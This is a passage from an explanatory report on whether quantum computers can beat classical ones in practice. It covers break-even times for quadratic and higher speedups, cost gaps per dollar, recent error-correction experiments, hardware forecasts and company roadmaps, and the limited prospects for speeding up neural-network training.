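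A more realistic case is simulated annealing, an optimisation method that makes random changes and accepts harmful ones less and less often. For a standard test problem with 512 switches, where every pair interacts, one quantum step takes about 2,600 Toffolis, or 440 milliseconds. A well-written classical program takes 7 nanoseconds per step. Even against a single core, the quantum computer would take 320 days to break even. By then the classical program would have taken 4 × 10¹⁵ steps, and most problems of this size need far fewer. A fair test would require a larger problem and therefore a longer run.

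Splitting a search across several machines speeds it up less on quantum computers than on classical ones. If K quantum computers share a Grover search of N candidates, each searches N/K of them in about √(N/K) steps. A hundred quantum computers are therefore only ten times faster than one, while a hundred classical processors are a hundred times faster than one.

Bitcoin mining is a search with a deadline. Miners look for an input whose hash, a scrambled output, falls below a target, and a new round starts about every ten minutes. In *Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining*, Dallaire-Demers (2026) calculated that each iteration of Grover's algorithm needs about 300,000 T gates to compute the hash. No single quantum computer could finish in time, so a miner would need many of them. At the difficulty of January 2025, these machines would contain about 10²³ physical qubits and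 draw 10²⁵ watts, compared with 15 gigawatts for the entire existing network. Dallaire-Demers assumed at least 3 watts per qubit. Even the most optimistic published figure, about a milliwatt, would lower the total by only a few thousandfold.

### Why larger speedups do much better

The degree of the speedup, d, matters so much because of the exponent 1/(d − 1). For a quadratic speedup the exponent is 1, so a millionfold classical advantage from parallel processors makes the break-even time a million times longer. For a fourth-power speedup it is ⅓, and the same advantage makes the break-even time only a hundred times longer. The table gives the break-even times that Babbush and colleagues calculated for the annealing example.

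| Speedup | One core | 1,000-fold parallel speedup | Million-fold parallel speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic (d = 2) | 320 days | 880 years | 880,000 years |
| Cubic (d = 3) | 58 minutes | 1.3 days | 40 days |
| Fourth power (d = 4) | 2.9 minutes | 29 minutes | 4.9 hours |

Only the first row describes a known algorithm for annealing. Fourth-power speedups are rare, though Matthew Hastings found one for recovering a hidden signal from a large, noisy array of numbers.

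Incudini and Mazzola may have found a larger speedup for a close relative of the annealing problem, in which the task is to draw random samples that favor good solutions. Earlier quantum methods were quantum versions of a classical program that proposes a random change and then accepts or rejects it. Their method also uses quantum simulation to propose the changes, which finds promising ones that a classical program would miss. They estimate that it needs roughly the sixth root of the classical number of steps. Under the same optimistic hardware assumptions, the break-even time falls from about 1,000 years to less than a day.

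The evidence for that speedup comes from exact calculations on problems with at most ten switches, which Incudini and Mazzola extrapolated to much larger ones. That extrapolation is a larger source of uncertainty than their choice to compare the quantum computer with a single sequence of classical steps on one fast chip. Parallel hardware would be a fairer comparison, but it would not change the conclusion much if the sixth-power speedup is real. By the formula above, a millionfold parallel advantage multiplies the break-even time by the fifth root of a million, about 16, so the quantum computer would still overtake the classical hardware within about two weeks.

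Exponential speedups can overcome a slow clock at small problem sizes. *Quantum-classical crossover in fault-tolerant quantum dynamics simulation* (2026) finds that a quantum computer simulates the motion of interacting particles faster than a classical one beyond a few tens of sites. Clock speed still determines whether a calculation finishes in a practical time. In a compilation by McArdle and colleagues, calculating the lowest energy of a molecule takes about 10⁹ Toffoli or T gates and 8 hours. A solid material needs around 10¹³ gates, which would take 14 years at the same speed. Users often have to repeat such runs for different arrangements of the atoms. Fixed overheads can also be so large that a large theoretical speedup never becomes useful. *A Realistic End-to-End Runtime Crossover Estimation for Quantum-Enhanced Training* (Wolf, Sakhnenko and colleagues, 2026) found that one quantum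 method of training neural networks becomes faster than classical training only for runs longer than 10¹⁹ seconds, over twenty times the age of the universe.

### How much work fits into each call?

In *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023) instead fixed the longest acceptable running time and calculated how complicated the subroutine could be. Their hypothetical quantum computer is far better than the one Babbush and colleagues assumed. It has 10,000 logical qubits, takes 10 microseconds per logical gate, and can apply gates between any two qubits and operate on all qubits at once. They compared it with a single classical chip like Nvidia's A100, released in 2020.

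The classical chip performs 195 trillion 16-bit operations per second and the quantum computer 10,500. The quantum figure counts only the multiplication of the 10 bits that hold a number's digits. Each multiplication runs 200 Toffoli-type gates in sequence and takes 2 milliseconds, so one multiplier completes 500 per second. A multiplier takes up the equivalent of about 474 logical qubits, nearly 90 per cent of which goes to magic-state factories. The machine has room for 21 multipliers, which gives the total of 10,500.

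Hoefler and colleagues set the limit at a million seconds, or 11.6 days, which they describe as roughly two weeks. In that time the quantum computer performs about 10¹⁰ operations. For this calculation they compared it with a specialised classical chip that performs 550 trillion operations per second, about 5 × 10¹⁰ times the quantum rate. A quadratic speedup therefore breaks even only after 5 × 10¹⁰ calls, but the time limit allows only a fifth of a quantum operation per call.

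| Type of operation | Quadratic speedup | Cubic speedup | Fourth-power speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit floating-point | 0.2 | 45,800 | 2.8 million |
| 32-bit integer | 0.003 | 1,630 | 130,000 |
| Single-bit logic | 68 | 12.5 million | 712 million |

Each entry is the largest number of operations per call that still allows break-even within the limit. A subroutine of 68 single-bit operations is too small for any realistic problem. For comparison, the Bitcoin hash takes about 300,000 T gates. Using the ordinary chip's 195 trillion operations per second instead of 550 trillion would raise the first entry only to about 0.6.

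Quadratic speedups have the best chance on problems that classical computers cannot split into parts that run in parallel. Hoefler and colleagues considered an extreme case in which the classical chip can do only one operation at a time and so loses nearly all its advantage. The budget then rises to several thousand 16-bit operations per call. They consider this case extremely unrealistic, since most subroutines have enough parallel work to use the whole chip.

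### How large is the gap?

The estimates of the quantum disadvantage measure different things.

| Estimate | What it compares | Classical advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Babbush and colleagues | Amount of hardware × time for one logic gate | about 10¹⁰ |
| Hoefler and colleagues | 16-bit operations per second on one machine of each kind | about 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Operations per dollar | about 10¹³ |

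The first two estimates agree partly by coincidence. Babbush and colleagues count a Toffoli gate as using more than ten qubit-seconds, because the factory ties up many physical qubits, and compare that with using a few transistors for less than a nanosecond. Hoefler and colleagues compare a single chip with a quantum computer that would have about 19 million physical qubits at distance 31. Neither estimate includes prices. If that quantum computer cost $300 million, about 10,000 times as much as an H100, the gap per dollar would be 2 × 10¹⁴.

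Quantum economic advantage depends on cost, so the third estimate is the most relevant, but its inputs are weak. Gundlach and colleagues start from IBM's 27-qubit Falcon processor, which rents for $1.60 a second. They assume 2 million physical operations per second and a hundredfold slowdown from error correction, which leaves about 10⁴ logical operations per second. Counting the qubits as working in parallel brings this to about 10⁵ operations per dollar. An H100 rents for $2–4 an hour, so a dollar buys about 20 minutes. At 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (double the rate given earlier, because it includes a mode that skips zeros), that comes to around 10¹⁸ operations, or 10¹³ times as many per dollar as the quantum processor.

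This calculation counts each of the Falcon's 27 physical qubits as a logical qubit. Gundlach and colleagues' formula gives (2 × 30 − 1)² = 3,481 physical qubits for one logical qubit at distance 30, so the Falcon has too few for even one. At the same price per physical qubit, a logical qubit would cost about $206 a second, and the gap would grow to about 2 × 10¹⁶.

The rental price has the opposite problem, because it reflects the scarcity of early machines more than the cost of building a qubit. At $1.60 a second, a year of continuous use costs $50 million. A machine with a million physical qubits would hold about 290 logical qubits, and if it eventually rented for the same price, the gap would shrink to about 6 × 10¹¹. Both calculations still count one quantum gate as equal to one FLOP, although a 16-bit multiplication takes 200 gates in Hoefler and colleagues' design.

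Forecasters should therefore treat 10¹³ as the middle of a range from about 10¹² to 10¹⁶. The uncertainty has little effect on the prospects for quadratic speedups. With a gap of 10¹³, Grover's algorithm needs a list of 10²⁶ entries to break even, and searching it would take 10¹³ steps, or about 30 years at 10⁴ steps per second. Gundlach and colleagues only count runs that finish within a month, so making the constants in their model more favourable to quantum computing barely changed the date at which Grover's search becomes worthwhile.

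A quantum computer can begin to save energy at a smaller problem size than the one at which it begins to save time. *Energetics of Fault-Tolerant Spin-Qubit Quantum Computation* (2026) compares the quantum Fourier transform with its classical counterpart and finds that the quantum version uses less energy from 45 qubits upward but is faster only from 57 qubits upward. The comparison favors the quantum computer, because the classical program outputs every value of the transform while the quantum computer gives a single measurement result.

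### Ways to make logical operations faster

With a quadratic speedup, making gates ten times faster shortens the break-even time a hundredfold, because the quantum computer completes each call faster and needs fewer calls to break even. Babbush and colleagues calculate that, against a 1,000-fold parallel classical program, annealing would break even after 8.8 years if Toffoli gates were ten times faster, 32 days if they were a hundred times faster, and 7.7 hours if they were a thousand times faster. They expected extra factories to provide a factor of ten to a hundred, and thought a factor of a thousand would probably require a major breakthrough.

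The most direct method is to use more qubits. Dallaire-Demers cites Daniel Litinski's example of a job with 100 logical qubits and 100 million T gates, where about 100 T gates can run at once.

| Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|
| 55,000 | 4 hours |
| 120,000 | 22 minutes |
| 330 million | 1 second |

The fastest version is over 14,000 times faster than the slowest and uses 6,000 times as many qubits. The job has a million layers of gates that must run in sequence, and the fastest version takes a microsecond per layer. That is close to the limit, because each layer has to wait for the previous layer's measurements and decoding. McArdle and colleagues calculate that the same approach, together with a different adding circuit, could cut the 33-bit addition from 1.6 milliseconds to about 20 microseconds. Extra qubits shorten the running time, but they don't much reduce the qubit time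 each operation uses. In Litinski's example, the number of qubits multiplied by the running time varies less than fivefold.

Transversal gates could reduce the resources needed as well as the time. They act on two logical qubits by applying a physical gate to each pair of corresponding physical qubits. These gates cannot spread errors within a logical qubit, so a few rounds of checks are enough, instead of a number proportional to the code distance. The gates require bringing distant qubits together, which is hard on a superconducting chip but well suited to neutral atoms, which lasers can move. However, operations on atoms are slow. Moving them for one such gate takes around a millisecond in a machine of moderate size, and measuring them takes half a millisecond.

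McArdle and colleagues compare two published designs for factoring a 2,048-bit number, each with about 20 million physical qubits. The neutral-atom design takes 5.6 days and the superconducting one 7.3 hours. The neutral-atom design takes only about 18 times as long, even though each round of checks takes 900 times as long, because newer methods save so much time. Part of the saving comes from magic states that take fewer resources to prepare. But these methods run gates in quick succession, which makes decoding harder, and no error-correcting code allows every necessary gate to be transversal. According to *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026), the non-transversal gates usually account for most of the physical operations.

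Other designs avoid some of these limits but introduce new ones. Connecting logical qubits over long distances in a regular pattern lets more steps run in parallel, and has cut estimated running times by a factor of 10 to 100 for certain problems in chemistry and code-breaking. Three-dimensional codes allow transversal versions of the gates that otherwise need magic states, and they require fewer repeated checks. But they take more qubits, and an early study found that they might not be better than magic states overall. Photonic machines, which use particles of light as qubits, could run physical operations billions of times per second, but McArdle and colleagues warn that they might have to run more slowly so that the classical decoder can keep up.

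Newer codes mostly save qubits instead of time. Bennink and colleagues cite one recent design with 584 physical qubits per logical qubit and another with 72. The second is a quantum LDPC code, a type that packs many logical qubits into one block and needs connections between distant qubits. McArdle and colleagues expect these codes to lengthen running times at first, because operating on one logical qubit inside a shared block is awkward. *Designer Codes from GALA* (2026), which presents such codes for neutral atoms, explains that fast transversal gates exist only where the code has the right symmetry, and that the more general method usually reintroduces a delay proportional to the code distance. Cheaper logical qubits would narrow the gap with classical computers per dollar, but they would not shorten a single long calculation.

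Bennink and colleagues still expect logical clock speeds below 100 kHz for useful subroutines. If every gate took 10 microseconds instead of 170, a quantum computer would break even on the annealing problem after about three years against a classical program with 1,000-fold parallelism, and after about 3,000 years against one with million-fold parallelism. Babbush and colleagues say that million-fold parallelism is achievable for annealing in practice. Faster gates could make quadratic speedups worthwhile for problems that are hard to divide among processors, but probably not for easily divided ones.

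### A theoretical limit on the cost of error correction

*Purely-logarithmic-time- and constant-space-overhead fault-tolerant quantum computation* (2026) describes a theoretical method of error correction that needs only a fixed multiple of the original number of qubits, however long the computation, as long as physical error rates stay below a constant threshold. The method multiplies the running time by a factor proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of the computation's size to the allowed error.

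Bharti, Haug and Tanggara (2026), in *Fault-tolerant quantum computation cannot be achieved with constant spacetime overhead*, proved in August that some growth is unavoidable. Spacetime overhead counts the physical qubits in use at each time step and adds them up over all the steps. The main theorem is about memory, the task of keeping K logical qubits intact for T steps with a total error of at most ε. At every step, each physical qubit is independently lost with the same fixed probability, and the machine learns which ones are gone. It may adapt its use of qubits to earlier measurements, and its repairs between steps are free of errors. Under these assumptions, the minimum total is proportional to

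T × (K + log(T/ε)).

A small example shows where the logarithm comes from. Suppose n physical qubits store one logical qubit, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of being lost at every step. The logical qubit can't be repaired if all n are lost at the same step, which happens with probability 0.01ⁿ. To keep the total risk over a billion steps to at most one in a thousand, 0.01ⁿ must be at most 10⁻¹², so n must be at least 6. A run 100 times as long needs one more physical qubit, so n grows with the logarithm of the number of steps.

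This extra overhead per logical qubit shrinks as the number of logical qubits, K, grows. Relative to a computer without errors, the total overhead is proportional to 1 + log(T/ε)/K. In the same example, this is about 29 for one logical qubit, 1.9 for 32 and 1.03 for 1,024. The theorem therefore rules out a constant overhead that holds for every number of qubits and every duration, but allows one for computations with enough logical qubits.

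Bharti and colleagues extend the favourable half of the result from memory to full computations, provided there is a family of codes that can perform a whole layer of logical gates in a constant number of steps, with a number of physical qubits proportional to the size of the code block and errors that fall exponentially as the block grows. If such codes exist, standard versions of Shor's algorithm could run with constant overhead, while Grover's search lies near the point where the logarithm starts to matter. Even for Grover's search, the logarithm matters little in practice, because with 128 logical qubits the expression is only 1.2, which is negligible next to a gap of 10¹⁰.

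## How fast are quantum computers improving?

The break-even times above assume large error-corrected machines that nobody has built. Accuracy has improved fastest. In Google's best experiment of 2022, a stored logical qubit failed in about 3 per cent of error-correction cycles. In October 2026, the rate was about 0.0005 per cent on a machine built by Quantinuum. Qubit counts have grown far more slowly, and the most accurate machine is slow. Forecasters therefore have no single trend like Moore's law to extend.

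### Neven's law

In December 2018, scientists at Google ran a calculation on their best quantum chip and reproduced it on a laptop. A month later, they needed a powerful desktop computer to match an improved chip, and by February they were running jobs on a million processors in Google's server network. Hartmut Neven, who led the laboratory, concluded that quantum computers were gaining on classical ones at a "doubly exponential" rate. Quanta Magazine's *A New Law to Describe Quantum Computing's Rise?* (2019) reported the claim, now known as Neven's law.

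Exponential growth runs 2, 4, 8, 16, while doubly exponential growth runs 4, 16, 256, 65,536. Neven reasoned that simulating n qubits takes a classical computer up to about 2ⁿ steps, and that n was growing exponentially as error rates fell. If a chip went from 10 good qubits to 20 and then to 40, the number of classical steps would go from about a thousand to a million and then to a trillion.

This measures how hard it is to imitate a quantum chip, not how much useful work the chip does. A lump of disordered magnetic material is also extremely hard to simulate, but it isn't a useful computer. An early essay, *Quantum Computers*, confuses the two when it claims that adding one qubit doubles a computer's speed. An extra qubit does double the number of amplitudes, but the practical gain depends on the algorithm. In a simulation of a magnet, a 51st logical qubit makes room for a 51st spin. In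 Shor's algorithm, two more logical qubits allow a number one bit longer. In Grover's search, one more qubit doubles the length of the list, but the search then takes 1.4 times as long.

Andrew Childs of the University of Maryland objected at the time that classical computers and algorithms also improve. In October 2019, Google announced that its 53-qubit chip had done in minutes what would take the fastest supercomputer 10,000 years. IBM, which had built that supercomputer, estimated 2.5 days, so the two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.5 million. According to *The power of quantum computers grows at a double exponential rate*, a set of notes on a later talk, Neven supported his law with a newer experiment that would take the best supercomputer a billion years. That is 100,000 times as long as Google's 2019 estimate, so the claimed progress is smaller than the disagreement between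 Google and IBM over the 2019 experiment.

The law also rested on only a handful of prototypes and a year or less of measurements, according to an article in The Conversation. In *Quanta of Solace*, Aaronson was reluctant to fit any curve to qubit numbers that had not exceeded about 50, though he thought sceptics now had to explain why progress would stop. Google's chips have since grown from 53 working qubits in 2019 to 105 in 2024, roughly doubling in five years, compared with two years for transistor counts under Moore's law.

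Quantum computers also lack the cycle of sales and reinvestment that sustained Moore's law. *Next Steps in Quantum Computing* (2019), a workshop report, judged that such a cycle was unlikely to start without more applications that small machines could run. Ezratty's *Is there a Moore's law for quantum computing?* (2023) likewise argued that the machines were not yet useful enough for economics to drive their improvement.

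### Sevilla and Riedel's forecast

In 2020, Sevilla and Riedel, in *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing*, made one of the first attempts to replace expert opinion with a fitted trend. They collected the qubit counts of 52 machines from 2003 to 2020, and had error rates for 40 of them. They then combined the two numbers in an index, the "generalized logical qubit". It divides a machine's physical qubits by the number that a surface code would need to make one logical qubit with an error rate of 10⁻¹⁸:

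physical qubits per logical qubit = (4 × log(√10 × p ÷ 10⁻¹⁸) ÷ log(0.01 ÷ p) + 1)²,

where p is the error rate of a physical two-qubit gate.

| Physical error rate | Physical qubits per logical qubit | Index for a 100,000-qubit machine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 46,800 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 3,970 | 25 |
| 0.05% | 2,280 | 44 |
| 0.01% | 900 | 111 |

Cutting the error rate from 0.5 to 0.1 per cent raises the index as much as building a machine with twelve times as many qubits. The index is undefined when the error rate is at or above the surface code's threshold of 1 per cent. Forecasters therefore can't judge progress from the number of qubits alone.

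Sevilla and Riedel fitted exponential trends to the record qubit counts and record error rates of superconducting machines since 2007, then combined the two trends. They repeated this on 1,000 random resamplings of the data to get a range of dates.

| Milestone | Index | Median date | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-concept fault tolerance | 1 | early 2030 | early 2026 to early 2033 |
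| Breaking 2,048-bit RSA encryption | 4,100 | early 2050 | mid-2039 to mid-2058 |

They considered the model optimistic because it assumes that the trends in size and accuracy both continue. It also combines the largest machine with the most accurate one, although larger machines in their data tended to have higher error rates. But the dates depended heavily on the starting year, and fitting only the data since 2014 gave much earlier ones.

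Hardware has since fallen behind the median forecast. The best machine of 2019 scored 0.0063. Quantinuum's Helios, which has 98 qubits and a two-qubit gate error of 0.079 per cent (Ransford, Allman and colleagues, *Helios*, 2025), scores about 0.03. That is growth of 1.3× a year since 2019, but reaching 1 by early 2030 would have required about 1.6× a year. The forecast was for superconducting chips, which score even lower than Helios, a trapped-ion machine.

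But the index is becoming a poor guide. It assumes an error rate of 10⁻¹⁸, which is far stricter than a first demonstration needs, and it assumes the surface code, which uses more qubits than newer codes. In 2024 Google showed that a larger code could protect a qubit better than a smaller one by a clear margin. Sevilla and Riedel had given proof-of-concept fault tolerance less than a 5 per cent chance before 2026. Some readers would say Google's result qualifies, and the forecast holds up only on Sevilla and Riedel's own stricter definition.

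Neutral-atom quantum computers have improved faster. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* fits the record results and finds that qubit counts have grown about 1.8× a year while gate errors have fallen about 40% a year. As in Sevilla and Riedel's model, the largest arrays and the best gates usually belong to different machines.

### Storing a logical qubit

The most useful number from an error-correction experiment is the factor by which errors fall each time the code distance rises by two, because that factor compounds. Google Quantum AI's *Suppressing quantum errors by scaling a surface code logical qubit* (2022) reported a factor of only about 1.04, with errors in 3.028 per cent of cycles at distance 3 and 2.914 per cent at distance 5.

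Google's Willow chip raised the factor to 2.14 in 2024. *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024) describes storing one logical qubit at distance 7 for up to 250 cycles. This took 101 of the chip's 105 qubits: 49 for the data, 48 for the checks and 4 to remove leakage, in which a qubit slips into a state that is neither 0 nor 1. The error rate was 0.143 per cent per cycle, and the logical qubit lasted 2.4 times as long as the chip's best physical qubit, according to *An Overview of Josephson Junctions Based QPUs* (2025). *Demonstration of Logical Error Suppression in a Surface Code Memory* (2026) reports that errors now fall with distance on IBM's hardware too.

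Lavasani, Reed and colleagues raised the factor to 12 on Helios (*Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, 2026). The machine moves its barium ions so that any two can interact. This suits the colour code, which is related to the surface code and can make every Clifford gate transversal. In each run, the team prepared a logical qubit in a known state, carried out 20 cycles of checks and read out the qubit.

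| Distance | Data qubits | Data and check qubits | Runs | Failures | Error rate per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 13 | 15,840 | 178 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 5 | 19 | 37 | 21,600 | 17 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 7 | 37 | 73 | 29,000 | 3 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |

The record of five errors per million cycles is based on three failures, so the true rate could easily be 3 or 9 per million. Errors fell about 14-fold from distance 3 to 5 and about 8-fold from 5 to 7. The fitted factor of 12 has an uncertainty range of 10 to 15. Much of the gain came from laser pulses that return leaked ions to a usable state. These pulses cut the logical error rate fourfold at distance 3 and eightfold at distance 5.

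Helios is much slower than superconducting chips. Willow takes about a microsecond per cycle, and an IBM chip with a less suitable layout took 8 microseconds, according to *Surface code scaling on heavy-hex superconducting quantum processors* (2025). Lavasani and colleagues tested neural-network decoders that process a cycle in 0.2 to 0.5 milliseconds, which they describe as ten times faster than Helios produces check results. A cycle on Helios must therefore take several milliseconds, so a million cycles would take about an hour, compared with about a second on Willow.

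### From storage to working gates

A computer also has to operate on its logical qubits, and there is less evidence on how well it can do this. Lavasani and colleagues ran random sequences of up to 209 Clifford gates on pairs of logical qubits. The probability that a gate failed was 9.5 × 10⁻⁴ without encoding, 7 × 10⁻⁴ at distance 3 and 7 × 10⁻⁵ at distance 5, about 14 times lower than without encoding. Distance 7 would have needed two patches of 73 qubits each, more than Helios has in total. In *Beyond NISQ* (2025), the physicist John Preskill had written that one of the next things he hoped to see was logical two-qubit gates that clearly outperform physical ones. Helios now has them for Clifford gates.

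Superconducting chips are further from this goal. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Surface code logical operations on a superconducting quantum processor*, built a complete set of Clifford gates at distance 3 on a 107-qubit chip at the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC). The chip can't move its qubits, so the team merged, split and reshaped neighbouring patches of surface code. A logical CNOT, which flips one qubit if another is 1, took six cycles. Average fidelity, which measures how close a gate is to the ideal, was 0.643 for the CNOT and 0.854 for a logical Hadamard gate. Part of the error came from preparing and reading the test states, but a good physical gate on a superconducting chip has a fidelity above 0.99, so encoding made these gates much worse. The team's achievement was to make the whole set work with repeated checks and without discarding any runs. Wang,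 Shen and colleagues (2026), in *A superconducting surface-code processor with lattice-surgery logical operations*, report related work from Zhejiang University.

Neither Lavasani and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues ran the T or Toffoli gates that make a quantum computer hard to simulate. The next steps on Helios are to prepare magic states accurately enough and to decode while the calculation is running, whereas Lavasani and colleagues did all their decoding afterwards.

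### Did IBM compute with 70 logical qubits?

In December 2026, Rojas (2026) wrongly reported in *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* both that IBM and the University of Chicago had used 70 error-corrected logical qubits for a calculation and that no supercomputer could check it.

The first version of *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity*, from July, describes running a random circuit on a line of 70 qubits, encoded in 97 physical qubits, and collecting 2,051 outputs in 16 minutes. In August, Manabe, Gu and Pan (2026) calculated the exact probability of each of those outputs in 37 minutes on 256 H100 GPUs (*Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*). They estimated that the GPUs could produce samples of the same quality in about 11 minutes, less time than the quantum computer took.

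Their program worked along the row of qubits instead of forwards in time, so the amount of computation it needed depended mainly on the number of layers of gates. Adding a 71st qubit would have increased that amount by about one-seventieth, whereas Neven's argument relies on each extra qubit doubling it.

IBM then joined the ends of the row into a ring, which defeats this method. *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (Martiel, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes the revised experiment, which used 64 logical qubits encoded in 76 physical qubits and produced 1,389 outputs in 14.5 minutes. No known classical method can practically reproduce them. This is a real quantum advantage for now, though the task has no use outside such tests.

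The experiment detects errors but doesn't correct them. Twelve check qubits can show that an error occurred among the other 64, but not what to repair. The team therefore discarded every flagged run and kept about 4 in 10,000. They estimate that the surviving runs had a fidelity of at least 0.349. Discarding runs quickly becomes impractical as circuits grow. Doubling the number of places where errors can occur would reduce the surviving share to roughly its square, about 1.5 in ten million, and collecting the same number of outputs would take about a month. Martiel and colleagues acknowledge that detection alone cannot scale indefinitely.

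The circuit's 314 T gates are also much easier to perform than T gates on an error-corrected computer, which need magic states. IBM's chip performs its T gates almost without error by adjusting the timing of its control signals, and the team placed them where they would not affect the checks' results.

### How large would a useful Helios have to be?

At an error rate of 10⁻¹² per cycle, 100 logical qubits could run for about ten billion cycles before an error became likely. If the error rate starts at 5 × 10⁻⁶ at distance 7 and falls twelvefold each time the distance increases by two, it reaches 1.7 × 10⁻¹² at distance 19 and 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ at distance 21.

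A colour code of distance d has (3d² + 1)/4 data qubits, which gives 7, 19 and 37 for the codes already tested, 271 for distance 19 and 331 for distance 21. A hundred logical qubits would therefore take about 27,000 to 33,000 physical qubits. Live Science's *A new record in quantum error correction* gives Quantinuum's own estimate as about 30,000, compared with about 900,000 for a superconducting rival. The same calculation with Willow's factor of 2.14 leads to distance 63 and about 800,000 qubits, so the comparison is reasonable for Willow as it performed in 2024. If better gates doubled Willow's factor, the total would fall to about 270,000.

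The figure for Helios includes only data qubits. The codes tested on Helios used almost as many check qubits as data qubits, which would bring the total to between 54,000 and 66,000. Patches could share check qubits, but each cycle would then take longer. Magic-state factories would need additional qubits.

The projection also assumes that the factor of 12 holds in a machine hundreds of times larger. With the neural-network decoders, the factor was only 7 or 8. At that level, the machine would need distance 23 and about 40,000 data qubits. Errors in idle ions, mostly related to moving them, already account for 36 per cent of what limits the factor, and a larger machine may have to move ions further.

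Rare faults are harder to rule out, because the distance-7 runs on Helios lasted only 580,000 cycles in total, too few to reveal a fault that occurs once in ten million. *Beyond NISQ* reports that bursts of errors overwhelm the code on Google's Willow about once an hour, or once every 3 billion cycles. These bursts alone would keep the error rate near 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per cycle, however large the code became. Google had already reduced them from one every ten seconds, so engineers may be able to remove most of the rest.

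Speed would still limit such a machine. At several milliseconds per cycle, an ion-based computer would take more than a year to run ten billion cycles, compared with about three hours at Willow's speed. Robin Blume-Kohout of Sandia National Laboratories, who was not involved in the Helios study, is more cautious than Quantinuum about how many qubits are needed. He expects a scaled-up version to reach useful reliability with fewer than a million physical qubits.

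### Company roadmaps and their record

Quantinuum (2026) expects to have Apollo, a universal fault-tolerant computer, available by 2029, and says that the accuracy of Helios is already in the range Apollo needs. Increasing the size is harder. Going from 98 ions in late 2025 to 27,000 in late 2029 would take growth of about 4.1× a year. The company's previous machine has 56 qubits, according to *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (2026), so the last step was less than a doubling. Apollo will therefore probably depend on more compact codes. In September 2026, Quantinuum ran one called Helix with only 10 physical qubits per logical qubit, though its error rate was ten times that of the colour code. The company warns investors that it may fail to scale up its systems or may miss the date.

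Google plans to build a machine with a million physical qubits by the end of the decade, according to the notes on Neven's talk. The plan has six milestones, and Google says it reached two of them, in 2019 and 2023. Google's Willow chip had 105 qubits in 2024, so reaching a million by 2030 would require the number of qubits to grow 4.6× a year. Between 2019 and 2024, the number of qubits on Google's chips grew about 1.15× a year.

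IBM announced in 2025 that it would build a machine called Starling by 2029, with 200 logical qubits able to run 100 million gates. It had earlier promised chips with 127, 433 and 1,121 qubits for 2021, 2022 and 2023, and unveiled all three on time. It missed its next target, more than 4,000 qubits in 2025, after switching to smaller chips with better gates. The change was probably sensible, since lower error rates greatly reduce the number of qubits needed.

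Other targets have a mixed record. Neven told Quanta Magazine in 2019 that Google expected to beat classical computers on some task that year, and in October Google announced that it had. In 2018 Rigetti, a smaller American company, promised a 128-qubit chip within twelve months but did not deliver it. The targets that companies met were for a chip of a given size or a single demonstration. The 2029 machines must combine many more qubits with accurate gates, magic states and live decoding, and no company has yet combined all of these even on a small scale. Therefore, 2029 is better treated as an early date for these machines than as a central estimate.

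## Could quantum computers train or run today's neural networks faster?

Quantum computers probably won't train or run today's neural networks faster within the next decade or two, unless someone finds better algorithms or makes quantum operations far faster. Gundlach and colleagues came to this conclusion after surveying quantum algorithms for each stage of deep learning, from preparing the data to running the finished network. Most of the algorithms save too few steps to make up for the quantum computer's roughly 10¹³-fold disadvantage in operations per dollar. Those that promise exponential speedups either need a kind of memory that nobody has built at a useful size or work only on unusual problems.

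| Task | Classical steps | Quantum steps | Break-even size N | Size today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply two N × N matrices | N³ | N² | 10¹³ | about 16,000 |
| Attention over N tokens, k of them relevant to each | N² | √k × N^1.5 | 10²⁶ × k | up to about a million |
| Find the best of N settings | N | √N | 10²⁴ | several hundred |
| Sort N data points into clusters | N | log N | 5 × 10¹⁴ | about 10¹³ tokens |

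The break-even size for settings is Gundlach and colleagues' own figure. The others follow from the 10¹³ disadvantage and the step counts, ignoring constants.

### Matrix multiplication and attention

Multiplying two N×N matrices the usual way takes about N multiplications for each of the N² entries in the product. A quantum computer can load a row and a column as two quantum states and run a "swap test", in which the probability of a given measurement result depends on how similar the states are. Estimating an entry to within an error ε takes about 1/ε steps, almost regardless of the row's length, so the whole product takes about N²/ε steps.

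Llama 3 405B, a large open model from Meta, represents each token by a list of about 16,000 numbers. For matrices of that width, the quantum method needs at most 16,000 times fewer steps but performs each step 10¹³ times more slowly, so it is still about 600 million times slower overall. Requiring an error of one part in a thousand, roughly the precision of a 16-bit number, makes 1/ε equal to 1,000 and reduces the saving in steps from 16,000-fold to 16-fold.

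At the break-even size, each matrix would have 10²⁶ entries, a hundred trillion times the number of parameters in a trillion-parameter model. No quantum algorithm could take fewer than N² steps, because writing down the product's N² entries takes that many. Faster quantum methods exist for products that are almost entirely zeros, or for computing a single statistic about the product, but the next layer of a neural network needs all the entries.

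Attention is the part of a language model that compares every token with every other token, which takes about N² comparisons for N tokens. If only k tokens are relevant to each one, Grover's algorithm can find them in about √(Nk) steps instead of N. With a million tokens and k = 100, that reduces the number of steps by a factor of 100, which is again far too small to offset a factor of 10¹³.

### Searching for better settings

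Before training a network, developers choose hyperparameters, such as how far each correction moves the parameters. Grover's algorithm could find the best of N combinations with about √N evaluations. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this would pay off only for searches of about 10²⁴ combinations, while the largest search they know of in deep learning tried several hundred. (This is lower than the 10²⁶ calculated earlier from today's slowdown, probably because their model allows for improving hardware.)

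Even that comparison is too favorable to quantum computers, because each evaluation involves training a network. A search of 10²⁴ combinations needs 10¹² quantum evaluations, one after another, which would take about 30,000 years even at one second each. The evaluations also have to be free of random errors, because such errors destroy Grover's speedup.

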